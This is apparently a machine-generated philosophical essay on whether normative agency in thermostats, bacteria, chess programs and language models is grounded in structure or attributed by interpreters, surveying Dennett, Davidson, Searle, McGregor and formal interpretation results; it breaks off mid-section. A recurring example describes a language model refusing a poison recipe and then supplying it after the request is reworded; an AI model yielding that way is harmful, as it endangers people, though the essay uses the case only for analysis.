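# Whether normative agency is grounded in a system's structure or attributed to it

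## What the question asks

Normative agency is the capacity to act under standards of one's own, and so to fail by them and not only by someone else's. People plainly have it, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about what else does and what having it consists in. Some explain it by a system's organisation, history or way of reasoning. Others hold that a system is an agent only under an observer's interpretation. Still others explain it in terms of communities whose members hold one another to account.

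Four systems illustrate the difficulty. A thermostat switches a heater on when a room falls below 20 °C and off when the room is warm enough. If the sensor drifts and the room settles at 16 °C, the thermostat has failed by the householder's standard, but the device itself seems no worse off.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* changes direction less often when it is swimming towards more concentrated sugar, so it gradually drifts towards food. A bacterium that drifts the other way starves, and it is tempting to call this bad for the bacterium, whether or not anybody is watching.

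When a chess program loses a game, it has lost by the rules of chess and disappointed its programmers, but has it failed by a standard of its own? The program picks moves that lead to positions it scores highly, and in many programs people wrote the scoring by hand. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) cites the developers' view that AlphaZero played better the less human input it had, but people still set winning as the measure of success.

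The last case is a language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Somebody asks it how to make a poison, and it declines, saying that it does not want to help people cause harm. Somebody then rewords the request, and the model supplies the recipe. Its developer will count this as a failure, but the model has failed by its own standard only if its statement about harm expressed a standard it had.

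### Norms, rules, goals and agents

*Defining Normativity* (2025) surveys a very large literature and points out that no definition of normativity is generally accepted. A modest notion is enough for the four cases. A norm is a standard by which what a system does can be correct or incorrect, not just a regularity in what it does. In the philosopher Laitinen's example, a norm makes driving on the right acceptable and driving on the left unacceptable, and it does so even if it is a bad norm that nobody has reason to follow. So whether a system has norms of its own is a separate question from whether those norms are good.

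A rule is a norm that ties an action to a condition, such as that a chess player in check must get out of check. A goal is a state to reach, such as checkmate or a room at 20 °C. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which later writers with quite different views take as their starting point, uses "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple systems, since both words refer to a condition that a process must meet. It first describes an agent, in deliberately uncontroversial terms, as "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment. It contrasts this description with looser definitions, including the one in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, which covers anything that "can be viewed as" perceiving and acting. The textbook's wording leaves open who does the viewing and whether that matters.

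Being open to assessment by a norm, conforming to it and being governed by it are three different things. Anyone can assess anything by any standard, so even a boulder can be judged a poor paperweight. A thing can also conform to a norm by accident. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C but its contacts have fused, so the heater runs all the time, and the room happens to lose heat at just the rate that keeps it at 20 °C. The room conforms to the setting and would pass an inspection, but the setting doesn't govern its temperature, because turning the dial would change nothing.

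A norm governs a system when it helps to explain what the system does. Departures from the norm set off corrections, and a different norm would have led to different behaviour. The philosopher Denis Walsh, quoted in Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), similarly describes goal-directed systems as changing their means to suit the circumstances while the goal stays the same.

A system must also be able to fail to meet a norm. Planets cannot "fail" to follow the laws of nature, as Barandiaran and colleagues remark, so those laws are not norms for planets. A chess program whose code lists only legal moves is in a similar position because it cannot break the rules of chess, although it can play badly.

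A system can be governed by a norm that is not its own, however. A working thermostat is governed by its setting in the sense just given, but the setting is the householder's. The competing accounts disagree about what else is needed for the norm to belong to the system.

### A working definition

Barandiaran and colleagues turn their loose description into three conditions, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for agency.

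*Individuality* requires that the system itself draw the boundary between what belongs to it and what does not. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell produces the membrane that encloses it. The paper supports this condition by arguing that if every agent needed another agent to draw its boundary, the second would need a third, and so on without end. This regress argument shows at most that some agents must draw their own boundaries, not that bacteria are among them.

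*Interactional asymmetry* requires that the system be the source of what it does. Barandiaran and colleagues first try to capture this through energy and then through statistical influence, and find exceptions to both. A gliding bird spends almost no energy of its own. A person who dives off a cliff falls in nearly the same way as a person who slips. They settle on modulation. Let S be the state of the system, E the state of its environment, and Q the set of conditions under which the two affect each other. The basic coupling is symmetrical:

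dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)  
dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

The asymmetry comes from a further equation, Δp = H(S), which holds only for a limited time and in which p is some part of Q. The diver's muscle movements are a change in S. They replace solid ground with free fall, which is a change in p, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The environment does not typically change the conditions of the interaction in this way.

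*Normativity* requires that the system regulate the interaction by a norm that it generates. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the patient's own body, but nobody calls it an action, because the patient does not regulate it by any norm. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that an observer's standards cannot supply this norm. They look for it in the conditions the system must meet to maintain itself.

Their verdicts on five cases show how the conditions work together.

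| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

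Warmth is good for a kitten by a norm that comes from its own body, but its mother keeps it warm. Something can therefore have a good and a bad of its own without being the agent of what happens to it.

Readers of this definition disagree about whether machines meet it. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI systems meet all three conditions, and meet the normativity condition trivially, because programmers build them to minimise an error or maximise a reward. But Longin also says the condition requires norms that the system itself generates, and a goal installed by a programmer does not obviously qualify. If it did, so would the thermostat's setting. Barandiaran, writing sixteen years after the joint paper, declines to start from robots because they depend on people for their design and continued existence. Neither the joint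 paper nor Barandiaran's later one requires agents to be alive. The 2009 definition allows for agents that do not metabolise, if their organisation sustains itself in a comparable way.

### Two levels of normative agency

A system has *minimal* normative agency if things can go well or badly for the system itself and it acts accordingly. Even a bacterium meets this definition. *Reflective* normative agency requires much more. A reflective agent acts on reasons it endorses, which means it can consider a reason, judge whether it is a good one, and act differently if it isn't.

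Longin's survey makes a related distinction between a broad notion of agency, which is the 2009 definition, and a narrow one from the philosopher Donald Davidson. For Davidson, behaviour counts as action only if the right beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. This requirement falls somewhere between the two levels, because a dog that digs where it believes a bone is buried may act for a reason without considering whether the reason is a good one.

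Barandiaran grants that bacteria are far from having intentions, so the bacterium is a candidate only for minimal agency. The language model is harder to place because it can give reasons for refusing, weigh objections to them and revise its answer, which looks like reflective agency, yet it is quite unclear whether anything is good or bad for it. Either reflective agency can exist without the minimal kind, or the model's reasoning is not what it appears to be, and accounts of normative agency disagree about which is true.

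### The structural and attributional theses

The *structural thesis* is that a system is an agent with norms of its own because of facts about the system, such as its organisation, history or way of reasoning. These facts would make it such an agent even if nobody ever interpreted it. The *attributional thesis* is that a system is an agent with norms of its own because an interpreter treats it as one, or would under suitable conditions, and that nothing else determines whether it is one.

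In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds a bold version of the attributional idea in Davidson and in Daniel Dennett, known for the intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this version, we can know by reflection alone that there is no gap between the truth about what a subject believes and desires and our best judgements about it. Byrne illustrates the idea with an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who can discover exactly what anyone believes and desires.

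Supporters of both theses can accept that a perfect interpreter would never be wrong about which systems have normative agency. They disagree about why. On the structural thesis, the interpreter is right because it responds to agency that is already there, as a perfect thermometer responds to the temperature. On the attributional thesis, the interpreter's judgment makes the system an agent, as a parliament's vote makes a bill law.

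Barandiaran defends the structural side by arguing that people readily but mistakenly see intentions in simple shapes that seem to chase one another on a screen, whereas they are right to see agency in dogs. Barandiaran adds that anyone who regards talk of agency as merely convenient still has to explain why it is convenient for some systems and not for others. That is a fair demand, but an attributional theorist can try to meet it by pointing to patterns in behaviour, without accepting Barandiaran's account of self-maintenance.

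The structural thesis does not require a sharp line between agents and everything else. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) distinguishes self-regeneration, goal-directedness, agency proper and the capacity to remake one's own norms, and presents them as conditions that researchers can test for at a stated scale.

### Three ways to depend on an observer

Both sides use the phrase "observer-dependent", and it covers at least three different claims.

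The mildest kind of dependence is *dependence for discovery*, which means that nobody can find out whether a system is an agent without observing it and exercising some judgement. With the bacterium, a microscopist has to tell swimming from drifting and decide which movements belong together as one response. But astronomers also had to interpret observations to work out the mass of the Moon, and the Moon had that mass before there were astronomers. So even if only an interpreter can tell that a system is an agent, it does not follow that the system is an agent only because somebody interprets it as one. The attributional thesis may still be true, but it needs some other argument.

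Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim, *frame-relativity*, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a frame: a boundary around the system, a set of variables to describe it, a principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones, and a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may fall inside or outside the boundary, depending on what the person is doing.

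Frame-dependence does not make agency depend on anyone's interpretation, at least not directly. A train moves at 100 km/h relative to the track and at zero relative to its own seats, and both would be true even if nobody measured them. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The objection fails if something other than an observer's preference favours one frame over another. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they leave open which principles for selecting one are defensible.

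The attributional thesis is a claim of *dependence for existence*: a system has normative agency only because of how somebody interprets it, or would interpret it. Money is the standard example of something that depends on people's actual attitudes. Searle (2006), in *Social Ontology*, observes that the physics and chemistry of a piece of paper do not make it a twenty-dollar bill, and that people's attitudes are an essential part of what does. Searle's rough test for this dependence is whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Gravity passes this test and money fails it. The test is only rough because consciousness also fails it, even though consciousness does not depend on any observer. A person's own norms fail it too, since they also require a conscious agent. A fact that fails the test may therefore depend on interpretation, but it need not.

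A fact can depend on observers for its existence without being a matter of opinion. A twenty-dollar bill has value only because people treat it as money, but anyone who thinks it is worth fifty dollars is wrong. Someone who thinks agency is attributed to a system can likewise say that some attributions of agency are mistaken.

Searle also argues that all functions are relative to observers, which would undermine the structural reading of the bacterium. His reason is that the notion of a function contains a normative element that the notion of a cause lacks. We say that the heart's function is to pump blood because we value life. If we valued thumping noises above everything else, its function would be to thump. By the same reasoning, the bacterium's sensing machinery would have the function of finding food only because somebody cares whether bacteria survive. Structural theorists answer that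 survival matters to the bacterium whatever anyone else values, and the biological accounts depend on whether that claim is justified.

### What turns on the answer for AI

Consciousness is a separate issue. The 2009 definition doesn't mention feeling, although "good or bad for the system" may suggest it. Chai and Railton describe agency through seven capacities, which come in degrees: representing the world and oneself, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. By that description, a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have some claim to be called agents. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that present AI agents have felt experience, and they leave open whether such agents would need consciousness or emotion to solve problems as generally as humans do.

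The answer affects how much a model's stated values explain. If a norm against causing harm governs the language model, it should affect what the model does in situations that nobody anticipated in training, including the reworded request. If the refusal and the sentence about harm are separate habits that training happened to produce together, we can predict little from the sentence about what the model will do next. New situations also matter to an attributional theorist, because an interpretation that no longer predicts conduct is no longer useful. But an attributional theorist takes the value to summarise a pattern in the model's conduct, while a structural theorist takes it to be part of what produces that conduct.

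The question also matters for responsibility. Chai and Railton propose holding AI agents to account much as the law holds corporations to account. Courts and regulators can fine a company, revoke its licence or break it up without supposing that it has a unified mind or moral emotions. Chai and Railton write that AI agents need only be able to pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and be susceptible to benefits and harms. That last requirement brings back the minimal level of normative agency, because a fine cannot penalize a system if nothing is bad for it.

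## Treating a system as an agent because it helps to predict it

The best-known attributional view starts from how people predict things. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three stances for predicting a system's behavior and argues that having beliefs and desires is just being reliably predictable from the third, the intentional stance. Each stance gives a different way to predict a chess program's moves.

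Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. For the program, this would mean tracing electrical currents through billions of transistors. Dennett assumes that this would always work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation before the program moved.

Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the system will do what its designers built it to do. They might read the program's code and find that it looks four moves ahead along every line of play, adds up the value of the remaining pieces and picks the move with the best total. They could then predict its move by working through the same steps on paper, but this is still slow, and the prediction fails if the hardware breaks down.

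A predictor who takes the *intentional stance* ignores the code as well. The predictor decides to treat the program as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires in light of those beliefs. The chess program ought to know the rules and the position and want to win, so the predictor expects it to leave your knight alone if it would lose a rook by capturing it. Often several moves look sensible, and the predictor can't tell which one the program will make. But Dennett points out that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have any merit, so ruling out the rest is already useful.

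The method relies on norms because it attributes the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. His rule for desires is to attribute the ones it should have, which for people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor first assumes that the system is perfectly rational, then relaxes the assumption where the system falls short. These are norms that the predictor uses, and showing that they are also the system's own takes a further argument.

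### What makes an attribution right or wrong

Dennett's true believers are systems whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great quantity. If any successful prediction were enough, everything would be a believer. Dennett imagines attributing to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that it would and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the stance gives us no new predictive power.

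People who choose to take the stance cannot choose whether it works. Anyone who treats the chess program as wanting to lose will mispredict most of its moves. That is why Dennett can call belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon" while holding that only someone who takes the stance can discern it. Dennett did not always sound so realist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 sketch of what Dennett saw as an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, but talk of them is "practically indispensable".

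On Dennett's view, an attribution can be right even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it item by item. He gives the example elsewhere of a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no line of its code specifies this and the tendency emerges from many other instructions. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett replies that this conflates two empirical claims. The first is that people's behaviour has a pattern we can describe in terms of belief and desire, which Dennett thinks is beyond doubt. The second is that a similar pattern in the brain produces it, which may well be true but needs separate evidence.

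A system's internal structure still matters indirectly. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about the mechanism makes its goal about temperature. If the thermostat gained a camera that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer other jobs it could do without changes to its organisation. It would also become more natural to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats. Dennett thinks there is no point in this process at which real belief begins.

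In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, sending a grid of 900 black and white dots one by one takes 900 bits. If the dots alternate in blocks of ten, the sender can instead use a short formula and add a list of any dots that break the rule.

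The test can still detect a pattern when many dots are wrong. Identifying one wrong dot takes about ten bits, since log₂ 900 ≈ 9.8. If the formula takes 100 bits, a grid with *k* wrong dots takes about 100 + 10*k* bits, which is less than 900 as long as *k* is below 80. More efficient codes allow more errors. When a random quarter of the dots are wrong, the best code needs about 730 bits on top of the formula, or about 830 in total. When a random half are wrong, no code is shorter than listing every dot, so the grid no longer has a pattern by this test.

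Dennett extends the idea to chess through the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that are each on or off. One rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. A large enough arrangement of cells could work as a general-purpose computer and play chess against itself. Someone could predict what it will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method takes far less work but is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray cells may disrupt it.

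Because the test allows for noise, two different patterns in the same data can both be real. One interpreter might use a simple scheme with many exceptions and another a complicated scheme with few, and both could make money betting on what comes next. Dennett concludes that two interpretations of the same person could predict equally well over the long run yet give different predictions about a momentous decision, and that no deeper fact would settle which interpretation gives the person's real beliefs.

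The same uncertainty affects norms. In a footnote, Dennett recalls an example in which two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as running different programs. Both say it sometimes makes errors, but they disagree about which outputs are errors. Dennett says there is no answer to which program it is really running. If he is right, there might be no fact about when a system fails, even if we knew everything about how it will behave.

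The indeterminacy is serious only where rival readings are about equally compact and accurate, which need not happen often. If a chess program gives away its queen in one rare kind of position, "it wants to win and it blundered" is shorter than "it wants to win, except in positions like this one", and will usually predict the program's moves just as well.

### Davidson on interpreting a stranger

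Donald Davidson gives norms of rationality an even larger role. His *radical interpretation* is the task of working out what a stranger believes, wants and means from behaviour and utterances alone. The technology site The Decoder contrasts it with David Lewis's less restricted version, in which the interpreter also knows all the physical facts.

Suppose a stranger says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby. If we knew that the stranger believed it was raining, we could guess what the words meant, and if we knew what the words meant, we could tell what the stranger believed, but at first we know neither. Davidson proposes that we assume the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things, and then look for the meanings that fit. This assumption is the principle of charity. Davidson thinks interpretation requires it, because if we could find no way of interpreting a creature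 as largely consistent and correct, we would have no reason to think that it had beliefs at all.

On this view, inconsistency is a failing in anyone who has beliefs, because being broadly consistent is part of having them. But this explains only the standards that apply to all believers, not how someone comes to hold a particular standard, such as never helping to poison people.

It is also unclear whether the norms bind the person being interpreted. Davidson compares interpretation to measurement. We can assign lengths to sticks only if, whenever one stick is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first is also longer than the third. This is a condition for measuring length and places no obligation on the sticks. People do seem to be at fault when they contradict themselves, perhaps because they can notice and correct the contradiction. If so, they are at fault because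 of something they can do rather than because of how others interpret them.

Dennett and Davidson also disagree about how much the differences between rival interpretations matter. Davidson likens them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison makes the differences look too harmless, since switching between the scales never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze.

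### McGregor's as-if agency

The cognitive scientist Simon McGregor developed the intentional stance into a formal approach in papers from 2016 and 2017. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), McGregor criticised the 2009 definition by Barandiaran and colleagues in his 2016 paper as phenomenological and difficult to formalise. It is not obvious how to tell from a record of a system's behaviour whether the system meets the definition's three conditions. The equations for modulation partly answer this complaint for interactional asymmetry. Normativity is harder, because a record of behaviour does not show which states are failures.

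McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, repeat the alternative that McGregor proposed in 2017. A system is an as-if agent with respect to a pair (*R*, *C*) if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that a formal theory of rationality *R* would recommend, given cognitive parameters *C*. Suppose *R* tells an agent to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

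Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

P(s) is the probability the agent gives to each state *s* of the world, and U(a, s) is the value of doing *a* in that state. *C* consists of these probabilities and utilities. For a thermostat, P can follow the sensor reading, and U can be higher for heating a cold room and for leaving a warm one unheated. The recommended actions then match the thermostat's switching, so it is an as-if agent with respect to that choice of *R* and *C*.

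A thermostat with fused contacts, which heats the room constantly, does not match those parameters, but it does match a different *C*, in which heating always has the higher utility. According to McGregor and colleagues, there is rarely only one reasonable way to treat a system as an agent, and theorems about attribution show how easy it is to find such a way.

The approach leaves open whether a "true" agent needs something more. Even if thermostats lack some essential property, as sceptics claim, we can still ask in what sense they behave like agents. McGregor's definition is therefore compatible with the structural thesis. A biologist could accept that a thermostat and a bacterium are both as-if agents, but hold that only the bacterium has norms of its own because only it maintains itself.

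Ohmura and colleagues object that predicting behaviour differs from finding the mechanism that causes it. They add that the result may depend on how much agency the observer expects. They distinguish pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating new goals and determining one's own acts. An observer whose theory covers only the pursuit of fixed goals might dismiss a newly generated goal as noise. The objection about mechanisms doesn't refute McGregor's definition, which was never meant to describe them, but it counts against treating as-if agency as a complete theory of agency.

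### Objections to interpretivism

*Interpretivism* is the view that having beliefs and desires consists in being interpretable as having them. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to be a counterexample. The argument runs as follows:

1. A machine could in principle store a sensible reply for every point in every conversation that could take place in an hour, and produce its side of the conversation by looking up each reply.
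2. The intentional stance would then predict its replies as well as it predicts a person's.
3. If being predictable in this way were enough for having beliefs, the machine would have beliefs.
4. But the machine has no understanding, because its programmers did all the thinking when they filled in the table.
5. So being predictable in this way is not enough.

Interpretivists often reply that nobody could build the machine. If a person can choose among just 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, the table needs 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett uses the same kind of growth to argue that brains must represent the world in some efficient way. So good conversation is strong evidence that a system has the right sort of internal structure. Block can accept this, because the first premise is only about what is possible in principle.

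Small tables of this kind already exist. Chess programmers have tabulated perfect play for endgames with up to seven pieces, and a program can win these endgames by looking up each move. An interpretivist can say that such a program really wants to win, in a very thin sense, or can require behaviour to come from the right kind of process, which concedes Block's point. The first answer is harder to accept for norms than for beliefs, because the aim of winning guided the people who computed the table but does not govern the program that reads it. If one entry is wrong, the program will make the same losing move whenever that position comes up, and nothing in the program will register or correct the mistake.

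John Searle objects that having an attitude is different from behaving as if one had it. A thirsty person is thirsty whether or not anybody says so. Philosophers call this original intentionality (Searle's word is "intrinsic"), where intentionality means being about or directed at something. Water flowing downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom, but it has only as-if intentionality. As-if descriptions fit almost everything, and most of those things have no attitudes. Searle concludes that having an attitude cannot consist in fitting such a description.

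Dennett happily quotes an electrician who said that lightning "always wants to find the best way to ground". He replies to the objection that any attempt to separate real believers from as-if ones would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary decision. In his view, there are only differences of degree, though the one between a thermostat and a person is vast. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a sharp line. But Searle's argument requires only a difference in kind between clear cases, which is compatible with vague borders. Biological theorists, for example, think there is such a difference between water and a bacterium, even if they cannot say exactly where life begins.

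A third difficulty is that interpreting is something agents do. If a system is an agent only because an interpreter treats it as one, and only agents can interpret, then the interpreter needs an interpreter too. The chain of interpreters either never ends, loops back on itself, or ends with an agent whose agency does not come from interpretation. In the last case, the attributional thesis is false of at least one agent. Barandiaran and colleagues used an argument of the same form about who draws an agent's boundary.

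Dennett can avoid the regress because his view requires only that the stance *would* succeed if somebody took it, so there need not be an actual interpreter. The compression test doesn't need one either. But this makes the view much less attributional than it first appears, because a system then counts as an agent due to a pattern in its behaviour that would exist even if there were no observers. The remaining disagreement with structural theorists is about whether the facts that matter are patterns in what the system does or the organisation that produces them. Davidson can accept the loop instead. He holds that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have thoughts at all, so interpreters would come into being together.

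Treating a system as an agent helps some predictors more than others. An engineer can predict what a simple thermostat will do without supposing that it believes anything. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict people particle by particle, also without attributing beliefs to them. If having beliefs depended on whether attributing them is useful, people would have beliefs relative to one another but not relative to the Martians, which seems absurd.

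Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that countless movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market. They would also have to see themselves as having beliefs and desires to observe, theorise and communicate. This answer shows that the pattern does not depend on the predictor's limitations, but not that the pattern amounts to belief, which Block and Searle deny.

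### Language models and quasi-beliefs

Disputes about the minds of language models often repeat these disagreements. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the disputes to deep-seated differences over the nature of language and cognition. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires under almost all the theories it considers. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretivism attributes too many mental states to artificial systems. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* is closer to Searle's position, arguing that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaning requires, although people can still gain knowledge from their outputs.

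David Chalmers tries to keep the useful part of interpretivism by introducing the term *quasi-belief*. On his definition, a system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of a system that believes *p* (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). Quasi-desires work in the same way. An interpretivist would say that this is what belief is, but Chalmers leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He admits that even simple systems have them. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the size of the flat and a quasi-desire to cover it.

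Congdon thinks quasi-desires are too easy to attribute, since even ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon also notes that telling a language model to play a villain can reverse its apparent beliefs at once. An interpretivist could reply that an actor's apparent beliefs also change with the role, and that the better interpretation is that the system is playing a part. But then the interpreter has to find something that stays the same from one part to the next.

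It is difficult to infer a language model's beliefs and desires from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* contrasts language models with dogs. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour what it believes about some unattended food. With a language model, we are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs. In ordinary conversation, a model's utterances are also its only actions, so when it contradicts itself we cannot check which statement it acts on.

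One response is to look inside the model as well. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recommends interpreting a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine internal representations and dispositions to act. This approach is closer to Lewis's version of radical interpretation than to Davidson's, and it would reveal that Block's system is a lookup table.

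The definitions of quasi-belief and quasi-desire do not mention norms. A quasi-desire does supply a kind of standard, because it can go unsatisfied, as when the vacuum cleaner gets stuck under a sofa. But wanting something is different from holding oneself to a standard. To have a "quasi-norm", a system would presumably also have to be interpretable as treating some of its own behaviour as mistaken and correcting it.

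On one interpretation, the model that refuses to give out a poison recipe until somebody rewords the request has a norm against helping people cause harm, and failed to recognise the reworded request as harmful. On another, its only norm is to refuse requests worded in certain ways, and it made no mistake. An interpretivist would choose between them by checking which predicts more of the model's other behaviour, such as whether it withdraws the recipe once someone points out the danger.

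The answer also depends on which entity we are interpreting. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the quasi-agent is a virtual entity bound to a conversation and its memory, rather than the underlying model. If the reworded request comes later in the same conversation, a single quasi-agent may have broken its own norm. If it comes in a new conversation, a different quasi-agent supplies the recipe, and the first one's refusal does not show that the second had that norm.

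## What can be proved about attributing beliefs and goals

Two interpretations of a language model may both fit everything it has done so far. More evidence might always rule one of them out, or rivals might remain even if we knew exactly how the model would respond to anything. Several researchers have approached this question mathematically by defining what it takes for an attribution of beliefs or goals to fit a system, then working out which attributions do.

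### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) covers beliefs but not goals. It defines a "machine" as a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the latest input. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns each internal state *y* beliefs about something hidden from the machine, in the form of a probability ψ(h | y) for each hypothesis *h*. The interpretation also includes a model φ(s | h), which gives the probability of input *s* if *h* is true.

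The map cannot be arbitrary, because the beliefs it assigns must change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Suppose the machine is in state *y*, receives input *s* and can then move to state *y′*. If the hidden fact stays the same over time, a consistent interpretation must satisfy

ψ(h | y) · φ(s | h) = P(s | y) · ψ(h | y′)

for every hypothesis *h*, where P(s | y) is the probability that the interpretation gave to *s* beforehand. Dividing both sides by P(s | y) gives Bayes' rule in its usual form. A more general equation covers hidden facts that change.

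One of their examples is a machine that only counts. It adds 1 when a coin lands heads and subtracts 1 when it lands tails. Suppose we interpret it as knowing that the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and as finding these equally likely when the count is 0. Each head then multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. A count of 1 must therefore mean 75% confidence that the coin favours heads, and a count of 2 must mean 90%.

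But we could equally suppose that the coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. Each head then multiplies the odds by 9, and a count of 1 means 90% confidence instead of 75%. The machine adds and subtracts 1 in either case, so its workings fit both readings equally well. A trivial interpretation is also possible, with a single hypothesis of which the machine is always certain, so that it never learns.

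Some machines allow only trivial interpretations. If a finite machine is so noisy that any state can follow any other, whatever the input, then every state could result from the same update, so all the states must stand for the same beliefs. Whether an interpretation fits is therefore an empirical matter, as Virgo and colleagues point out, because it depends on measurable transitions. If several interpretations fit, however, the machine's internal dynamics do not determine which to adopt. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which uses a similar kind of map without probabilities, concludes that this choice is up to the observer.

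A consistent interpretation can also attribute false beliefs to a system. The counter is interpreted as believing that its inputs are independent coin tosses, even if somebody is feeding it strictly alternating heads and tails. This is a strength of the approach, because it allows a system to be mistaken.

### Adding goals and actions

A machine that only updates beliefs has no goals. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds them by using a standard decision problem, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An agent acts repeatedly in a world whose state it cannot observe directly, though it gets sensor readings that depend on that state. Its actions influence both the next state and a numerical reward. A solution maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best action depends only on the agent's current beliefs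 *b* about the hidden state, so we can write it as π\*(b).

The machine now also produces an output ω(m) in each internal state *m*. We can interpret it as solving a given problem if it meets two conditions. The beliefs ψ(m) must update by Bayes' rule, taking the machine's own actions into account, and the output must always be the best action given those beliefs:

ω(m) = π\*(ψ(m))

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is the first of two possible states. The machine takes one action when this number is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise.

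Biehl and Virgo's machine never receives the reward. The reward and the hidden state belong to the interpretation and need not exist physically. This makes the attributed goal much weaker than a norm that governs the system. Turning a thermostat's dial changes what the thermostat does, but the machine may contain nothing corresponding to the reward that anyone could change.

The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating and perfectly chosen actions, a standard people would rarely meet. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these assumptions for precision, not realism.

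### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

McGregor and colleagues, whose definition of as-if agency came up earlier, consider only what a system does, not its internal states. They represent its behaviour as a *transducer*, which at each step produces an output, possibly at random, and receives an input. It then becomes a new transducer, which describes how the system will behave from then on, given that output and input. Outputs can depend on earlier inputs but not on later ones.

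A *policy* is a transducer that takes in sensor values and outputs actions. The person interpreting the system knows its whole policy, including how it would respond to sequences of inputs that never occur. If several interpretations still fit, more observations of the system's behavior would not rule any of them out.

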